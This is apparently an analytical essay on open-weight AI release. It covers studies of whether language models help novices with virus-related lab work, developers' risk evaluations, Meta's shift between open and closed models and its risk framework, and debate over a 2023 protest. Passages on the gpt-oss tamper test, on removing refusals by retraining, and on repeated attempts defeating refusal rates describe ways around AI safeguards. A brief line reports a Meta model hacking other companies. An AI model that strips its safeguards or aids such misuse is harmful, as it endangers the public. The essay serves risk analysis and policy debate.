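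### Whether beginners can use it in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) tested whether language models help novices with laboratory work. Active Site, a research group in Massachusetts, recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off.

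Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%), so the models did not help people finish. There were signs of a smaller benefit. People with models got further through almost every stage, and 68.8% of them succeeded at growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. Across all the tasks, the researchers' best estimate was that models made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource.

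Active Site's study is the best on the question so far. All the models were hosted, but the study is still relevant to open weights because its filters were switched off, which removed one of the main advantages of hosting. The result is reassuring about the models of mid-2025. Active Site wrote in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* that it gave the group some confidence that there was no large effect.

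A later analysis makes it less certain that hands-on skill was the real obstacle, which many people thought the trial had proved. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a November 2026 study by SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reexamined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. They looked at one task in which people had to choose materials and a method on a computer before doing the practical work.

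According to the original analysis, 56 people in the model group chose the right materials, and only 12 of them succeeded. This made the practical work look very hard. But many people ordered several materials and then used the wrong ones, often after the models gave them bad advice. Only 29 went into the laboratory with a plan that could work. Their success rate was 41% (12 of 29), about twice what the original figures implied.

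Rodriguez and colleagues found that models from 2026 no longer made these mistakes and handled badly worded questions better. They think a new trial could find more uplift. SecureBio has long warned about this risk and may be inclined to read the data this way, but the recount is based on what people wrote in their notebooks and is hard to interpret differently. Other SecureBio scientists argue in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak) that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience is a weak safeguard.

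The UK government's AI Security Institute reported stronger effects in its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It found that non-experts were almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus with models as with the internet alone, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. In the report, the institute also said that models were up to 90% better than human experts at helping people fix failed experiments.

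The institute said that novices with models could succeed at hard laboratory tasks too. But their success doesn't show that the models helped, since five of Active Site's participants succeeded with only the internet.

These results are fairly consistent with each other. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that models may help people much more with work on a computer than with work at the bench. The implications for the risk of an attack are less clear. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that if a future trial found a fivefold improvement, forecasters would expect human-caused outbreaks to become twice as likely. They thought other obstacles would remain even then.

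### How developers judged their own models

By mid-2025, two leading AI companies were taking precautions in case their best models could help people make biological weapons. In May, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections, called ASL-3, because it could no longer rule out that the model would substantially help someone with basic technical training make such a weapon, though it had not established that the model would. In Anthropic's own controlled trial, participants with Opus 4 did 2.53 times as well as those without it, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework*. In July, OpenAI classed its ChatGPT agent as "High" in biological capability, also as a precaution.

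A few weeks later OpenAI published the weights of a different model, gpt-oss. Before the release, it attacked the model as a determined downloader might, which Meta's critics had wanted in 2023. Its staff trained one version, with access to a web browser, to be as good as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and trained another for hacking. OpenAI's *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* reported that the altered versions still did worse than o3, which was below the "High" level.

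This is a much better test than measuring how often the original model refuses. It also gives developers a practical way to act on the precedent argument, since they can test each new model and publish only those that stay below the threshold. Its weakness is that OpenAI set the threshold, ran the test and decided whether to release the model. Someone with better methods might also get more harmful help from gpt-oss later, when OpenAI can't withdraw it.

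Reflection AI used a different standard for Beam. It rated the model's biological risk "Limited" because Beam did not materially change the threat compared with similar open models. The company had 20 people without a scientific education spend five hours planning how to recreate the 1918 virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

Nine of the ten people with Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten with Kimi K3. The Beam group averaged 0.4 and the Kimi group averaged 6.6, but one Kimi user, who scored 56, accounted for most of the difference. Reflection AI concluded that neither model offered beginners material help.

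The low scores are mildly reassuring, and Reflection AI was frank about the small sample. But the trial had the same flaw as the hackathon three years earlier, because nobody worked with only the internet. It could show which of the two models helped more, but not whether either helped more than the internet alone. Beam's lower score might also come partly from its refusals. In another test, it declined 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, compared with at most 35.9% for Kimi K3, and people who download Beam can train it to stop refusing.

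The larger problem is the choice of baseline. If every new open model raises the danger by 10% over the last one, each developer can truthfully call its contribution small, but after ten releases the danger will have grown by about 160%. Comparing an open model only with other open models therefore misses the trend that worried Amodei and Barnett. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each release with existing tools and closed models, and note that most evaluations still don't do this systematically.

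Open models still lag behind closed ones in some dangerous skills. The American and British governments tested Kimi K3's hacking ability in July 2026 (NIST, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It scored 32.2% overall, while the leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, 2026). This gap gives defenders with access to better models some time to prepare. The tests did not cover biology, where the best open models already beat the expert benchmarks.

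### Attacks, and Amodei's forecast

None of these studies is evidence that anyone has used an open model to kill people. In September 2026, the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* still treated the first such attack as a future event and made nine predictions about how it might happen.

The same month, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. Anthropic blocked them (Gounder, 2026, *Anthropic report*). The developer of a downloaded model would not have seen the same work, so the absence of known cases involving open models is less reassuring than it seems. However, a successful attack that killed many people would be hard to miss.

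In 2023, Amodei estimated how long AI would take to fill in the missing steps in making a biological weapon. That period has passed, and he was largely right about the models' knowledge. They went from giving patchy help to outscoring most virologists in under two years, and by 2025 OpenAI and Amodei's own company, Anthropic, could no longer rule out the danger he had described.

It is less clear that the models could guide a beginner through the whole process. The Active Site trial took place two years after his testimony, with the filters off, and the models gave wrong advice at important points. Rodriguez and colleagues report that those mistakes had gone by 2026, which is just about within the forecast period. But better advice on a computer doesn't prove that people would succeed in a laboratory, and only another trial like Active Site's could settle that. The lack of an attack doesn't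 refute him either, because he spoke of a risk and didn't predict an attack.

But if much better models barely helped beginners in the laboratory in 2025, Llama 2 is very unlikely to have given them a workable route to a weapon in 2023.

### Safeguards that survive a download

In 2023 nearly everyone in the dispute assumed that a person who downloaded a model could remove any safeguard. Refusals are easy to remove because training a model to refuse leaves the underlying knowledge in it. Researchers have since tried to keep that knowledge out by deleting documents about dangerous biology from the training text.

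*Deep Ignorance* (2025) reports the most encouraging results. The researchers compared models with 6.9 billion parameters trained on filtered and unfiltered text. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered ones on general knowledge but much worse on questions related to biological threats, in some tests no better than guessing. The researchers then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million fragments of text about biological threats. The filtered models resisted this far better than models with protections added after the main training.

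This is progress, and it weakens the assumption that releasing a capable model must also mean releasing dangerous abilities. An attacker now needs to find and prepare a lot of specialised text, not just some examples of compliance. But the filtered models could still use dangerous information when given it, for instance through a search tool, so a patient attacker could supply the missing documents. The experiment also used small models, and a much larger one might infer some of the removed material from the biology left in its training data.

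Filtering has to happen before training, so it can't repair a model that people have already downloaded. Developers also have to choose to do it. Reflection AI removed duplicates, pornography and personal data from Beam's training text, and said that filters for specific harms would come later. Beam scored highest, by a narrow margin, among the 13 open models on the test about dangerous human pathogens.

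## What Meta did with its later models

The precedent argument depended on a prediction that Meta would keep publishing its models' weights as the models became more capable. Meta's main decisions since then are a fair test of that prediction.

| Model | Date | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 (8 and 70 billion parameters) | April 2024 | Published |
| Llama 3.1 (up to 405 billion) | July 2024 | Published |
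| Llama 4 Scout and Maverick | April 2025 | Published |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Withheld |
| Muse Glimmer (30 billion) | August 2026 | Published |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | September 2026 | Undecided at release |
| Muse Spark Open (816 billion) | October 2026 | Published |
| Muse Wonder | By October 2026 | Withheld |

### Larger open models, 2024 and 2025

Meta released Llama 3 less than seven months after the protest and the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 three months later. According to Meta's technical paper on these models, training the largest took almost 50 times as much computing as training the largest Llama 2. Amodei had described growth rates that implied at least a thirtyfold increase in all the inputs to training over two years. Meta exceeded that in one year with computing alone, though it was partly catching up with its rivals. On MMLU, an exam-style test, the 405-billion-parameter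 model scored about 87%, up from Llama 2's 68.9% and roughly level with the GPT-4 of 2023.

Zuckerberg explained the decision in an open letter, citing the danger of concentrated power as well as business reasons. Meta had suffered from its dependence on Apple's phones and did not want to depend on a competitor's AI in the same way. It also didn't make its money by selling access to models, so giving one away cost it little. That last reason would no longer apply if Meta started charging for access.

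Meta also had better safety evidence than its critics had produced in 2023. It asked pairs of people to plan a fictitious chemical or biological attack, some using only the internet and others also using the model, and found no significant difference between the two groups. Harris's demonstration lacked this comparison, and the result supports Meta's decision to publish the model.

Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025 and announced a much larger one, Behemoth, which it did not release that year. Press reports attributed the delay to disappointing performance. According to *Life After Llama*, an article from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, critics alleged that Llama 4's training data contained answers to the tests used to judge it. Meta had also lost its lead in open-weight models to the Chinese company DeepSeek. *Meta Superintelligence* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou,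 2025) called this "the real wake-up call" for Meta.

### The turn to closed models

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and made Scale's co-founder, Alexandr Wang, its chief AI officer. Zuckerberg told staff that summer that Meta was still committed to its upcoming models Llama 4.1 and 4.2, according to Quartz's *Mark Zuckerberg sees 'the beginning of a new era' for humanity*.

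A month later he was more guarded in public. Fortune reported that he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". This was a concession to the precedent argument, because it allowed that Meta might one day have a model it should not publish. But he named no ability that would make a model too dangerous. Meta was also losing ground to competitors that charged for their models. Its new research group gave priority to models that Meta could keep proprietary and sell access to, according to The Star's *Five takeaways from Zuckerberg’s 6,500-word manifesto on AI* (2026).

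The first of these was Muse Spark, which Meta released on 8 April 2026 without its weights. People could use it for free in Meta's app, and selected partners got early API access. Meta did not disclose the model's number of parameters.

Meta did not cite danger as its reason for withholding Muse Spark's weights. *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), which Meta published on the day of the release, reported strong safeguards in every category of risk measured and found that the model lacked the autonomy to escape human control. It also said that Meta's safety standards were the same for open and closed models. If Muse Spark was as safe as this suggests, the commercial explanation for withholding the weights is more convincing.

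The training data filtering that Meta described for Muse Spark would still apply to a downloaded copy, but the guardrails in Meta's apps and the monitoring of live traffic would not. Meta therefore had more to do before it could reasonably release the model for download.

### Open releases resume

On 10 August 2026 Meta published Muse Glimmer, which can run on a laptop. Meta trained it by distillation, in which a small model learns from the output of a larger one, in this case Muse Spark. The licence was more generous than Llama 2's. Meta used Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence, according to *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026).

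In an essay published the same day, Zuckerberg argued for openness mainly because of the danger of concentrated power, but he also appealed to national interest. He wanted American open models to be the best in the world and asked the US government to remove obstacles to them. In *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*, Nolan (2026) suggested more self-interested motives. Meta's recent models had fallen short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and openness gave the company a way to stand out and a political argument for government support.

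Muse Spark Open, which followed on 15 October, was a much better test of the precedent argument than Glimmer, which was too small to test it very hard. Meta started from Muse Spark 1.2, released in August, and gave it extra safety training so that it would behave safely without the guardrails of Meta's own services (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). It can work through long programming tasks as an agent, and Meta showed it running on two linked desktop computers. In their 2023 press notice, the protesters had warned about models that act without a person approving each step, and Meta had now published such a model and recommended it for that use.

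Whether Meta's model was the most capable open model depends on the task. In Meta's comparison, it came first at choosing and using software tools, with 89.2% on a test called MCP-Atlas. On a coding test, Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 76.4, behind Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 at 85 and two other Chinese models. Someone who wanted to write malicious code with a downloadable model probably already had a better one. That lowers the marginal risk of Meta's release only if the baseline is other open models.

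Meta's stated reason was that it wanted everyone to have access to "the best models", but by then it had better ones. Muse Spark 1.3 had come out in early September, and Meta had not decided whether to publish its weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Muse Wonder was more advanced, and Meta kept it closed. According to Kitson, Wang said that Meta generally does not publish its most advanced technology for reasons of security and performance. This is the clearest case of Meta giving safety as a reason to withhold a particular model, though Wang also cited performance. Meta published no performance figures for Muse Wonder, so outsiders can't tell how much more dangerous it might be.

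The licence for Muse Spark Open lets developers adapt the model and use it in their own products for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement once its annual revenue passes $20 million. Llama 2's licence had restricted only the very largest technology companies. The new clause applies to much smaller firms and protects Meta's income by targeting those most likely to compete with it for customers.

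Kitson also linked the release to European law, which exempts open-source models from some paperwork. The exemption was probably a minor motive at most, because it does not cover models that carry "systemic risk". Constantin pointed out that a frontier release would fall into that category.

Claims that Meta has also released an open Llama 5 remain unconfirmed. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) listed only Muse models as current, and The Star wrote in August that Llama appeared to be heading for retirement.

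### Where Meta's framework draws the line

In 2023 Meta had not said at what point it would stop publishing weights. It published its first thresholds in February 2025 and replaced them in April 2026 with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*. By October Meta was calling it the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework, and it may have changed some details since April.

The April version covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. For each, Meta lists catastrophic outcomes and the ways in which a model might help bring them about. It then rates the model before adding safeguards:

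- **Moderate or lower:** The model could not substantially contribute to any of these outcomes. Meta can release it.
- **High:** Releasing the model could substantially contribute to one. Meta can release it only after showing that safeguards bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical:** Releasing the model could make a catastrophe possible that would not be possible otherwise, and safeguards could not prevent this, or merely continuing to develop it could contribute to one. Meta must bring the risk down before it continues.

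Meta's baseline is better than Reflection AI's. Meta asks whether people could already cause the same catastrophe "without access to general-purpose AI", rather than with another open model. A series of slightly more dangerous releases would therefore not make the next one look harmless. Meta also tests comparable models, but it uses them to predict how its own will perform and to put the results in context.

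To rate cyber risk, for example, Meta first gives the model simple hacking challenges and counts a challenge as solved if the model succeeds at least once in ten tries. If the model solves fewer than 75% of the challenges in every category, Meta rates its risk moderate or lower. This threshold is stricter than it sounds, because a model that succeeds on only 13% of its attempts at a challenge will, if the attempts are independent, succeed at least once in ten tries about 75% of the time.

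A model that passes 75% in any category provisionally counts as high until Meta has tested it on more realistic tasks. It keeps that rating if, for example, it breaks into a simulated corporate network from start to finish without setting off the standard alarms.

Meta takes into account that people may remove safeguards. If it is considering an open release, Meta says it will assume that attackers can retrain the model. It also says it will train the model in the dangerous subject, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

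But the framework's example of an adequate safeguard against biological misuse is a model that refuses or answers safely at least 80% of the time on a test called BioTIER, and at least 40% of the time when testers use typical attacks. A model that refused only 40% of such requests would be easy to defeat. If each attempt had an independent 60% chance of working, someone who tried five times would have a 99% chance of getting at least one unsafe answer.

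Meta says it may set a higher bar for riskier releases. But even a perfect refusal rate would offer little protection once a model's weights are published, because a few hundred dollars of retraining was enough to remove Llama 2's refusals. If Meta applies its own assumption about attackers, a model rated high before safeguards should hardly ever qualify for open release unless its safeguards can survive retraining.

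Meta announced that Muse Spark Open met the framework's thresholds, but did not say whether it had rated the model moderate from the start or had used safeguards to lower the rating from high. The release would be easy to defend if the initial rating was moderate, but would depend heavily on the additional safety training if it was high.

Meta released the weights of Muse Spark Open with a document giving detailed results, and said a full evaluation report would be available soon. In April it had promised to update a model's safety report promptly when the model moved from closed to open release. Outside experts would read the full report after people had already copied the weights.

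By August, one of Meta's models was among those that had hacked other companies, which is some reason to worry about mistakes. Fortune (2026) did not name the model, so the hacking doesn't necessarily contradict Meta's finding in April that Muse Spark lacked dangerous autonomy.

### Who decides

Under the April framework, either the chief AI officer (Wang) or the director of alignment and risk can approve a release. The director works under Wang, who is also responsible for making Meta's models competitive. Other staff review the risk assessment, but the framework does not give anyone outside that chain of command a veto over an individual model.

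According to Sources, a technology newsletter, a new board committee is responsible for the check by independent directors that Zuckerberg promised in August. The committee has power over the rules, which a company in a hurry may be tempted to relax. It is less clear whether the committee can stop a release. An audit could come after the release, which would be too late if the weights had been published.

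The committee also depends on Zuckerberg, because his special shares let him effectively choose Meta's board. Sources thought the real test would be whether the committee could block a model when commercial pressure was highest. Meta did not mention the committee in its announcement of Muse Spark Open, so the first large release since the essay provides no evidence either way.

### How well the prediction held up

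The critics were right that Meta would publish much stronger models. In 2023 it published a chatbot that was poor at writing code, and three years later it published one that can carry out long programming projects by itself. Elmore and Amodei both described this progression, and people who thought Llama 2 was harmless were right not to treat its harmlessness as settling the debate.

They were less right about Meta's policy. Meta apparently published no major language model for the sixteen months between Llama 4 and Muse Glimmer, and it has withheld at least one stronger model. It did this even though, as *Life After Llama* noted, many developers had built products on Llama and were unhappy about the change. Meta reversed course fairly easily when its interests changed, so the idea that Llama 2 would commit it to openness looks like the weakest of the three ways one release might lead to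 another.

Defenders of open release had said that a developer could publish harmless models and stop before the dangerous ones. Meta has shown that it can stop releasing models openly, but not that it would do so because a model was dangerous. It kept Muse Spark closed when it wanted something to sell, even though it reported that the model was safe. Six months later, when it had newer models to sell, it openly released a later and presumably more capable version. Meta did extra safety training in between, so caution may have played some part, but the timing fits the commercial explanation at least as well.

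Since August, Meta seems to have had a policy of keeping its best model and publishing one a step behind. This has some safety value because it resembles the staged release that Seger and colleagues recommended and gives defenders a little time with the stronger model.

But a company that always publishes its second-best model will publish the third model in the worked example, which does 9 units of net harm, once it has a fourth. Only a limit on what a published model can do, such as the one in Meta's framework, would prevent that, and Meta has not yet publicly withheld a model from open release for crossing that limit.

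### Whether other developers followed Llama 2

Many more companies publish the weights of strong models now than in 2023, including several in China. Meta could have caused some of this, but the companies might have done the same without it. Evidence of Meta's influence would include a developer that had planned to keep its weights private and changed its plan after July 2023, or records from the time showing that decision-makers cited Llama 2 as a reason to publish.

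Chinese developers' decisions to release model weights mostly did not depend on Meta. Researchers at Tsinghua University and the company Zhipu AI published the weights of a 130-billion-parameter model in 2022 and of a small chatbot in March 2023, both before Llama 2. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave reasons for his company's openness that would have applied without Meta. He told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in 2024 that keeping a model closed gives only a temporary advantage, and that openness earns respect and attracts talented people.

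Meta's influence on how Chinese laboratories built their models is much better documented. DeepSeek wrote in the paper on its first large language model that the detailed design largely followed LLaMA's. In January 2025 it trained some Llama models on the output of its R1 model and published the results. This is good evidence that Meta's openness helped a competitor, as critics had feared. It doesn't show that DeepSeek would otherwise have kept its weights private, and much of the help came from the first LLaMA and Llama 3 rather than Llama 2.

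The French company Mistral AI has a closer connection to Meta's models, since two of its three founders had worked on the first LLaMA at Meta. Mistral released its first model two days before the protest and advertised that it beat a Llama 2 model nearly twice its size. But the founders had started the company in the spring, before Llama 2 came out, so Llama 2's release can't have inspired them to start it.

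The most useful case is gpt-oss, because OpenAI changed its mind about releasing model weights. It had not released the weights of a large language model since 2019. In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that he thought the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about openness. When gpt-oss came out that August, he said that without it the world would mostly have built on Chinese open models. His statements and their timing suggest that DeepSeek, not Meta, prompted the change. Llama 2 could have contributed only indirectly, by helping DeepSeek get started.

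DeepSeek's success had also prompted Meta's reorganisation, and Meta now cites Chinese competition as a reason to publish. According to Kitson, Wang expects developers in China to use Muse Spark Open and would welcome it. A norm of open release therefore seems to exist, and companies in China and the United States respond to each other's releases. Meta helped create this norm in 2023, but it would be hard to show that the norm depended on Llama 2.

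### Whether the protest changed anything

No public evidence links the 2023 protest to any of these decisions. Meta next published a larger model, and it kept publishing models for a year and a half. When it closed its models, its executives talked about safety in general terms, while reporters pointed to money and competition. Employees may have read the flyers and argued about them at work, so the protest could have had an influence that left no trace, but the timing gives no reason to suspect that it did.

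The framework's origin is easier to trace. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, Meta and 15 other companies promised governments that they would publish thresholds for severe risks, and Meta published its first version just before the deadline in February 2025. The Seoul summit followed up on one at Bletchley Park, which the British government had announced in June 2023, before either of Elmore's protests that autumn.

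## Disagreement among safety advocates about the message and the method

Richard Ngo objected to the protest's wording within a day of the invitation. His comment under Elmore's announcement on the Effective Altruism Forum got 125 points from readers' votes, more than the announcement's 114. Commenters disagreed about how to describe the models Meta had already published and whether a street protest would help, but hardly anyone defended publishing ever stronger models.

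### "Fundamentally unsafe"

Ngo objected mainly to the invitation's first sentence, which called Meta's frontier models "fundamentally unsafe". He thought they were nowhere near as dangerous as the models most AI safety people worry about. Sceptics often dismiss AI safety because current models aren't dangerous, so he wanted the organisers to be clear about what they meant by "safe". Otherwise the protest might seem to be about chatbots saying bad things. He suggested they say they were protesting against Meta's release policy because of what future models might do, rather than against its past releases.

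Elmore replied that she meant both. She said the models were unsafe now because of what people could use them for, and that releasing later ones would be more unsafe because of what those models could do.

Ngo answered that Elmore was using one word for two very different claims. He called this a motte and bailey, a debating move in which someone makes a bold claim, retreats to a modest one when challenged, and later returns to the bold one. Someone might take "fundamentally unsafe" to mean that Llama 2 could cause a catastrophe, then find that the organisers could only show that people might misuse it. Even if Elmore believed both claims, Ngo thought she should focus on the one about future models, because it was more important and the field agreed on it.

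He also worried that broad use of "unsafe" would make the AI safety community "look like miscalibrated alarmists", and that in five or ten years its policy proposals would be less credible because its earlier predictions had turned out false. The evidence on Llama 2 since then mostly supports him. A politician who took the sentence literally in 2023 would now have some reason to discount the next warning.

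Several people thought he was worrying too much. Greg Colbourn pointed out that climate protesters had not made climate scientists look like alarmists. But climate scientists have their own institutions and reports, and the public can tell them apart from people blocking a road. AI safety was a much smaller field in 2023, and some of its researchers, writers and grantmakers planned to join the protest.

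A commenter called simeon_c agreed that calibration was good but doubted that any social movement had achieved it. Even Henry Spira, a thoughtful animal rights campaigner, had used very simple messages in public. simeon_c guessed that alarmism had helped the climate movement, although it left many people with exaggerated beliefs. The commenter thought a blunt protest movement would be welcome as long as a moderate faction existed too. That may be right, but people remember the movements that succeeded, and many failed ones may have exaggerated just as much.

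Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, doubted that the public would distinguish "Meta's models are unsafe" from "Meta's policy is unsafe". He guessed that most people hear both as "Meta's AI work is bad", and that this is enough to pressure a company. His own campaigns had often won detailed policies with much vaguer protests. He thought precision mattered more when advocates help write laws or negotiate with companies.

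If Johnston was right, a precise slogan would have worked just as well, and Ngo would have had no objection. Johnston therefore needed another reason to prefer the blunt one, and his was that the protest should also address present harms. Ignoring them might provoke the complaint that talk of extinction is a distraction, and including them could bring in allies. Johnston wanted governments to treat frontier models like nuclear power plants, which have to meet a long list of safety criteria. If that list included respect for intellectual property, artists and writers might help to pass such a law.

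A commenter called orthonormal preferred to argue directly about extinction risk, since polls suggested many voters were open to that argument. Campaigners who talked mainly about moderate harms might get laws that addressed only those harms. For example, a law requiring Meta to train its models to refuse more firmly might satisfy someone worried about hateful text, but downloaders could still undo the training.

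Elmore left the sentence in, and the little evidence of how readers understood it favours Ngo. When DailyAI quoted the invitation, it kept her warning about more advanced models, but an ellipsis replaced her explanation that publishing weights lets people remove the safety measures, which was her reason for calling existing models unsafe. On LessWrong, a commenter asked Elmore whether the protest was about chatbots using a racial slur or a superintelligence killing everyone. She answered that stopping irreversible proliferation could reduce almost all harms from AI, but that her own motive was existential risk. One article and one comment can't show how most people read the sentence, but this was the confusion Ngo had predicted.

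### Two corrections to the announcement

Elmore did remove another accusation that Ngo disliked. The original invitation told Meta to stop "free-riding on the goodwill of the open-source community" and cited the Open Source Initiative's view that Llama was not open source. Ngo called this a "grab-bag accusation" because it seemed to criticise Meta for not being open enough, while the rest of the invitation criticised it for being too open. Elmore replied that people trust open source because of its history in software, and that publishing weights is different.

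Ben West defended Elmore with an analogy. If Meta falsely claimed that its models were curing cancer, people could fairly object to the goodwill it earned from the claim, even if Meta's policy was more likely to cure cancer than hers. Steven Byrnes replied that if Meta gave in and actually started curing cancer, onlookers would think it had responded sensibly, and would be baffled if the protesters came back a week later to say it had made things worse.

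Byrnes was right about the risk. Meta could have answered the complaint about the label by dropping its licence restrictions and publishing its training data, and the protesters would have been no happier. The complaint was accurate but didn't belong in a list of demands. Elmore conceded that it was "maybe too subtle for a protest" and removed it two days before the event.

A LessWrong reader made the other correction, pointing out to Elmore that Meta's base models had no safety measures to remove. Elmore promised to change her wording where she could.

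The correction gave her a more direct complaint about Meta, because the base models had no refusal training for anyone to undo. Another reader thought the chat models were arguably more dangerous, because they are easier to direct towards a particular goal. But a protester who didn't know about the base models would have been at a disadvantage when talking to someone from Meta.

### Whom a protest could persuade

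One reader, chinscratch, suggested that protesters practise persuading Meta employees. Someone at the sign-making party could play a sceptical employee, and the people who answered well could carry signs inviting questions. The reader suspected that Meta attracted researchers who weren't worried about safety and who then reassured each other in internal discussions. In chinscratch's view, the best result would be a few employees speaking up in those discussions.

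Another reader, Defacto, asked for more detail on what the protest should achieve, from immediate impressions to later press coverage. Elmore agreed that people knew less about protests than she had thought, and said she would give more priority to a document explaining them. She hoped to reach both Meta's employees and the wider public. An engineer at Meta needs an argument that holds up under technical questions, while a passer-by first needs to know what a model weight is.

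Some people on LessWrong doubted that a protest was the right method. One called it "kind of cringe" and thought this might be because protesting is what the weak side does, so someone like Yann LeCun would see the protesters as people he could safely ignore.

Another commenter gave a more useful explanation, that protest suits problems that persist because few people are paying attention, though almost everyone would object if they did. Shouting makes sense when someone attacks you in an alley because nobody who comes to look will side with the attacker. But if many people disagree with you and you shout, they mostly learn that you are louder and more annoying than they are. The commenter thought AI risk was an issue on which many people disagree, and that a protest against free releases was especially likely to go badly.

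Elmore replied that the controversy was mostly on LessWrong and in the technology industry. She argued that the wider public already wanted to slow AI down, and that press attention could teach people about model weights. If she was right, a protest about AI in general had more existing public support than her critics thought.

### What the polls asked

Elmore cited as evidence *Poll Shows Overwhelming Concern About Risks From AI*, published by the Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute (AIPI), which campaigns for a cautious approach to AI. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,001 American voters for AIPI in July 2023, and AIPI reported that 72% preferred to slow AI development and 8% preferred to speed it up.

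Those two figures seem to come from different questions. In AI Impacts' *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list that the group kept updating, 72% wanted to slow development and deployment and 12% wanted to speed them up. The 8% comes from a question in which 82% wanted to go "slowly and deliberately".

Respondents also had no option to say that the current speed was about right, at least as AI Impacts gives the questions. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports on another 2023 survey that offered a similar option. In that survey, 49% said AI development was too fast, 30% said the pace was fine and only 2.5% said it was too slow. That is still strong support for caution, but well short of 72%.

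Wording similarly affected answers to questions about a pause, as AI Impacts' list shows. The list includes a poll by Rethink Priorities, the think tank where Elmore used to work.

| Question put to Americans in 2023 | Cautious answer | Opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month pause on some AI development, after reading a message in favour (YouGov, April) | 69% | 13% |
| Six-month pause, in a follow-up poll with some changed questions (YouGov, April) | 58% | 23% |
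| Pause on AI research, after reading arguments for and against (Rethink Priorities, April) | 51% | 25% |
| Legally enforced pause on advanced AI research (AIPI, July) | 49% | 25% |
| Whether "we should open source powerful AI models", after brief arguments (AIPI, September) | 47% | 23% |

The question about open source is the closest to the protest's subject. AIPI's *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models* came out six days before Elmore's announcement and covered 1,118 voters. Opponents of open release outnumbered supporters by two to one, which is some evidence against the worry that the public would see Meta as generous and the protesters as mean. But the opponents, at 47%, were not a majority, and about 30% of voters chose neither answer.

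The question was also about "powerful" models. A voter could agree with the protesters about those and still think Llama 2 was fine, which was roughly Ngo's position. So the poll supports his preferred message, but it doesn't show whether voters would have accepted that Meta's existing models were unsafe. AIPI deliberately simplified the question because it thought few respondents would know what a model's weights were, a problem the protesters also faced, with less time to explain.

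Polls offer some support to both sides of the argument between Johnston and orthonormal. AIPI's *Overwhelming Majority of Voters Believe Tech Companies Should be Liable for Harm* reported that 46% of the same sample would rather focus on powerful unknown threats, against 22% for weaker threats known to be near, which favours orthonormal. But AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) concluded that people thought most about misinformation, automation and loss of privacy, and less about loss of control. People may choose the larger threat when a pollster offers it but otherwise worry more about their jobs.

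Americans may not think about AI much. AI Impacts noted that fewer than 1% named it as the country's most important problem. This helps Elmore's case for protesting, since attention might lead more people to act on a view that is already popular. It also means that many of the poll answers were probably shallow. One LessWrong commenter warned that people often oppose a new technology but come to like it once it is familiar. Elmore shared this fear and said it was one reason this was an important time to set policy.

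AIPI's polling continued to find caution in 2024. TIME reported that voters might be broadly sceptical of open-source AI, and that 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred a careful approach that kept dangerous tools from terrorists and foreign adversaries, though mentioning terrorists in a question tends to encourage that answer.

### From weights to a pause

Elmore planned to ask for a pause at her next events, partly because model weights were difficult to explain. She also wrote that a pause would address every kind of harm from AI, so people could support it for quite different reasons. She called a pause "sort of automatically a big tent" and the release of weights more of a one-off issue.

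This also avoided the dispute with Ngo, because Elmore no longer needed to say whether Llama 2 was unsafe. People who think current models are harmful and people who think future ones might be can support a pause under the same slogan.

But she risked losing supporters such as Matthew Barnett, who objected to Meta's releases but not to AI development in general. Colbourn had been delighted that Barnett planned to come, and wrote that opposition to open-sourcing frontier AI could attract a broader coalition. Colbourn was probably right about people who already followed AI closely, since agreeing that Meta should keep its model weights private is easier than agreeing that the whole industry should stop. But more of the public can understand a pause, and the polls suggest that about half or more would support one.

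Meta could also have met the demand about weights by itself at any time. A lasting pause needs action by governments, probably several, so the demand in the simpler message was much harder to meet.

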